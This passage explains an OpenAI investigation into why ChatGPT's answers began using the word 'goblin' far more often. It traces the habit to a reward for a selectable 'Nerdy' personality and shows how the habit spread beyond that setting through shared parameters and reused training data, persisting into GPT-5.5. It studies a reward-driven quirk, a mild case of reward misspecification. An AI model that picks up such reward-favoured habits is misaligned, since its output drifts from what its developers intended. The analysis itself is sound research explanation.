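OpenAI has traced a harmless habit of ChatGPT in more detail. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff later found the word concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. These answers made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the word's uses, about 78 times the rate in other answers.

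The staff then compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher, with a positive difference in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. The answers were not matched on other features, so those with goblins may have been more playful in general, which the reward was meant to encourage. But by Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule, goblins would have become more common whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or only the playfulness.

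Mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present. The formula for the optimal policy would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. Developers can spread it further by reusing the model's answers as training examples. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and its investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

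OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human choices, another language model's judgements or something else. The case therefore shows that a small bias in a reward can reach a product, but not that pairwise labels caused the bias.

Removing a reward does not remove a habit that is already in the training examples. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.
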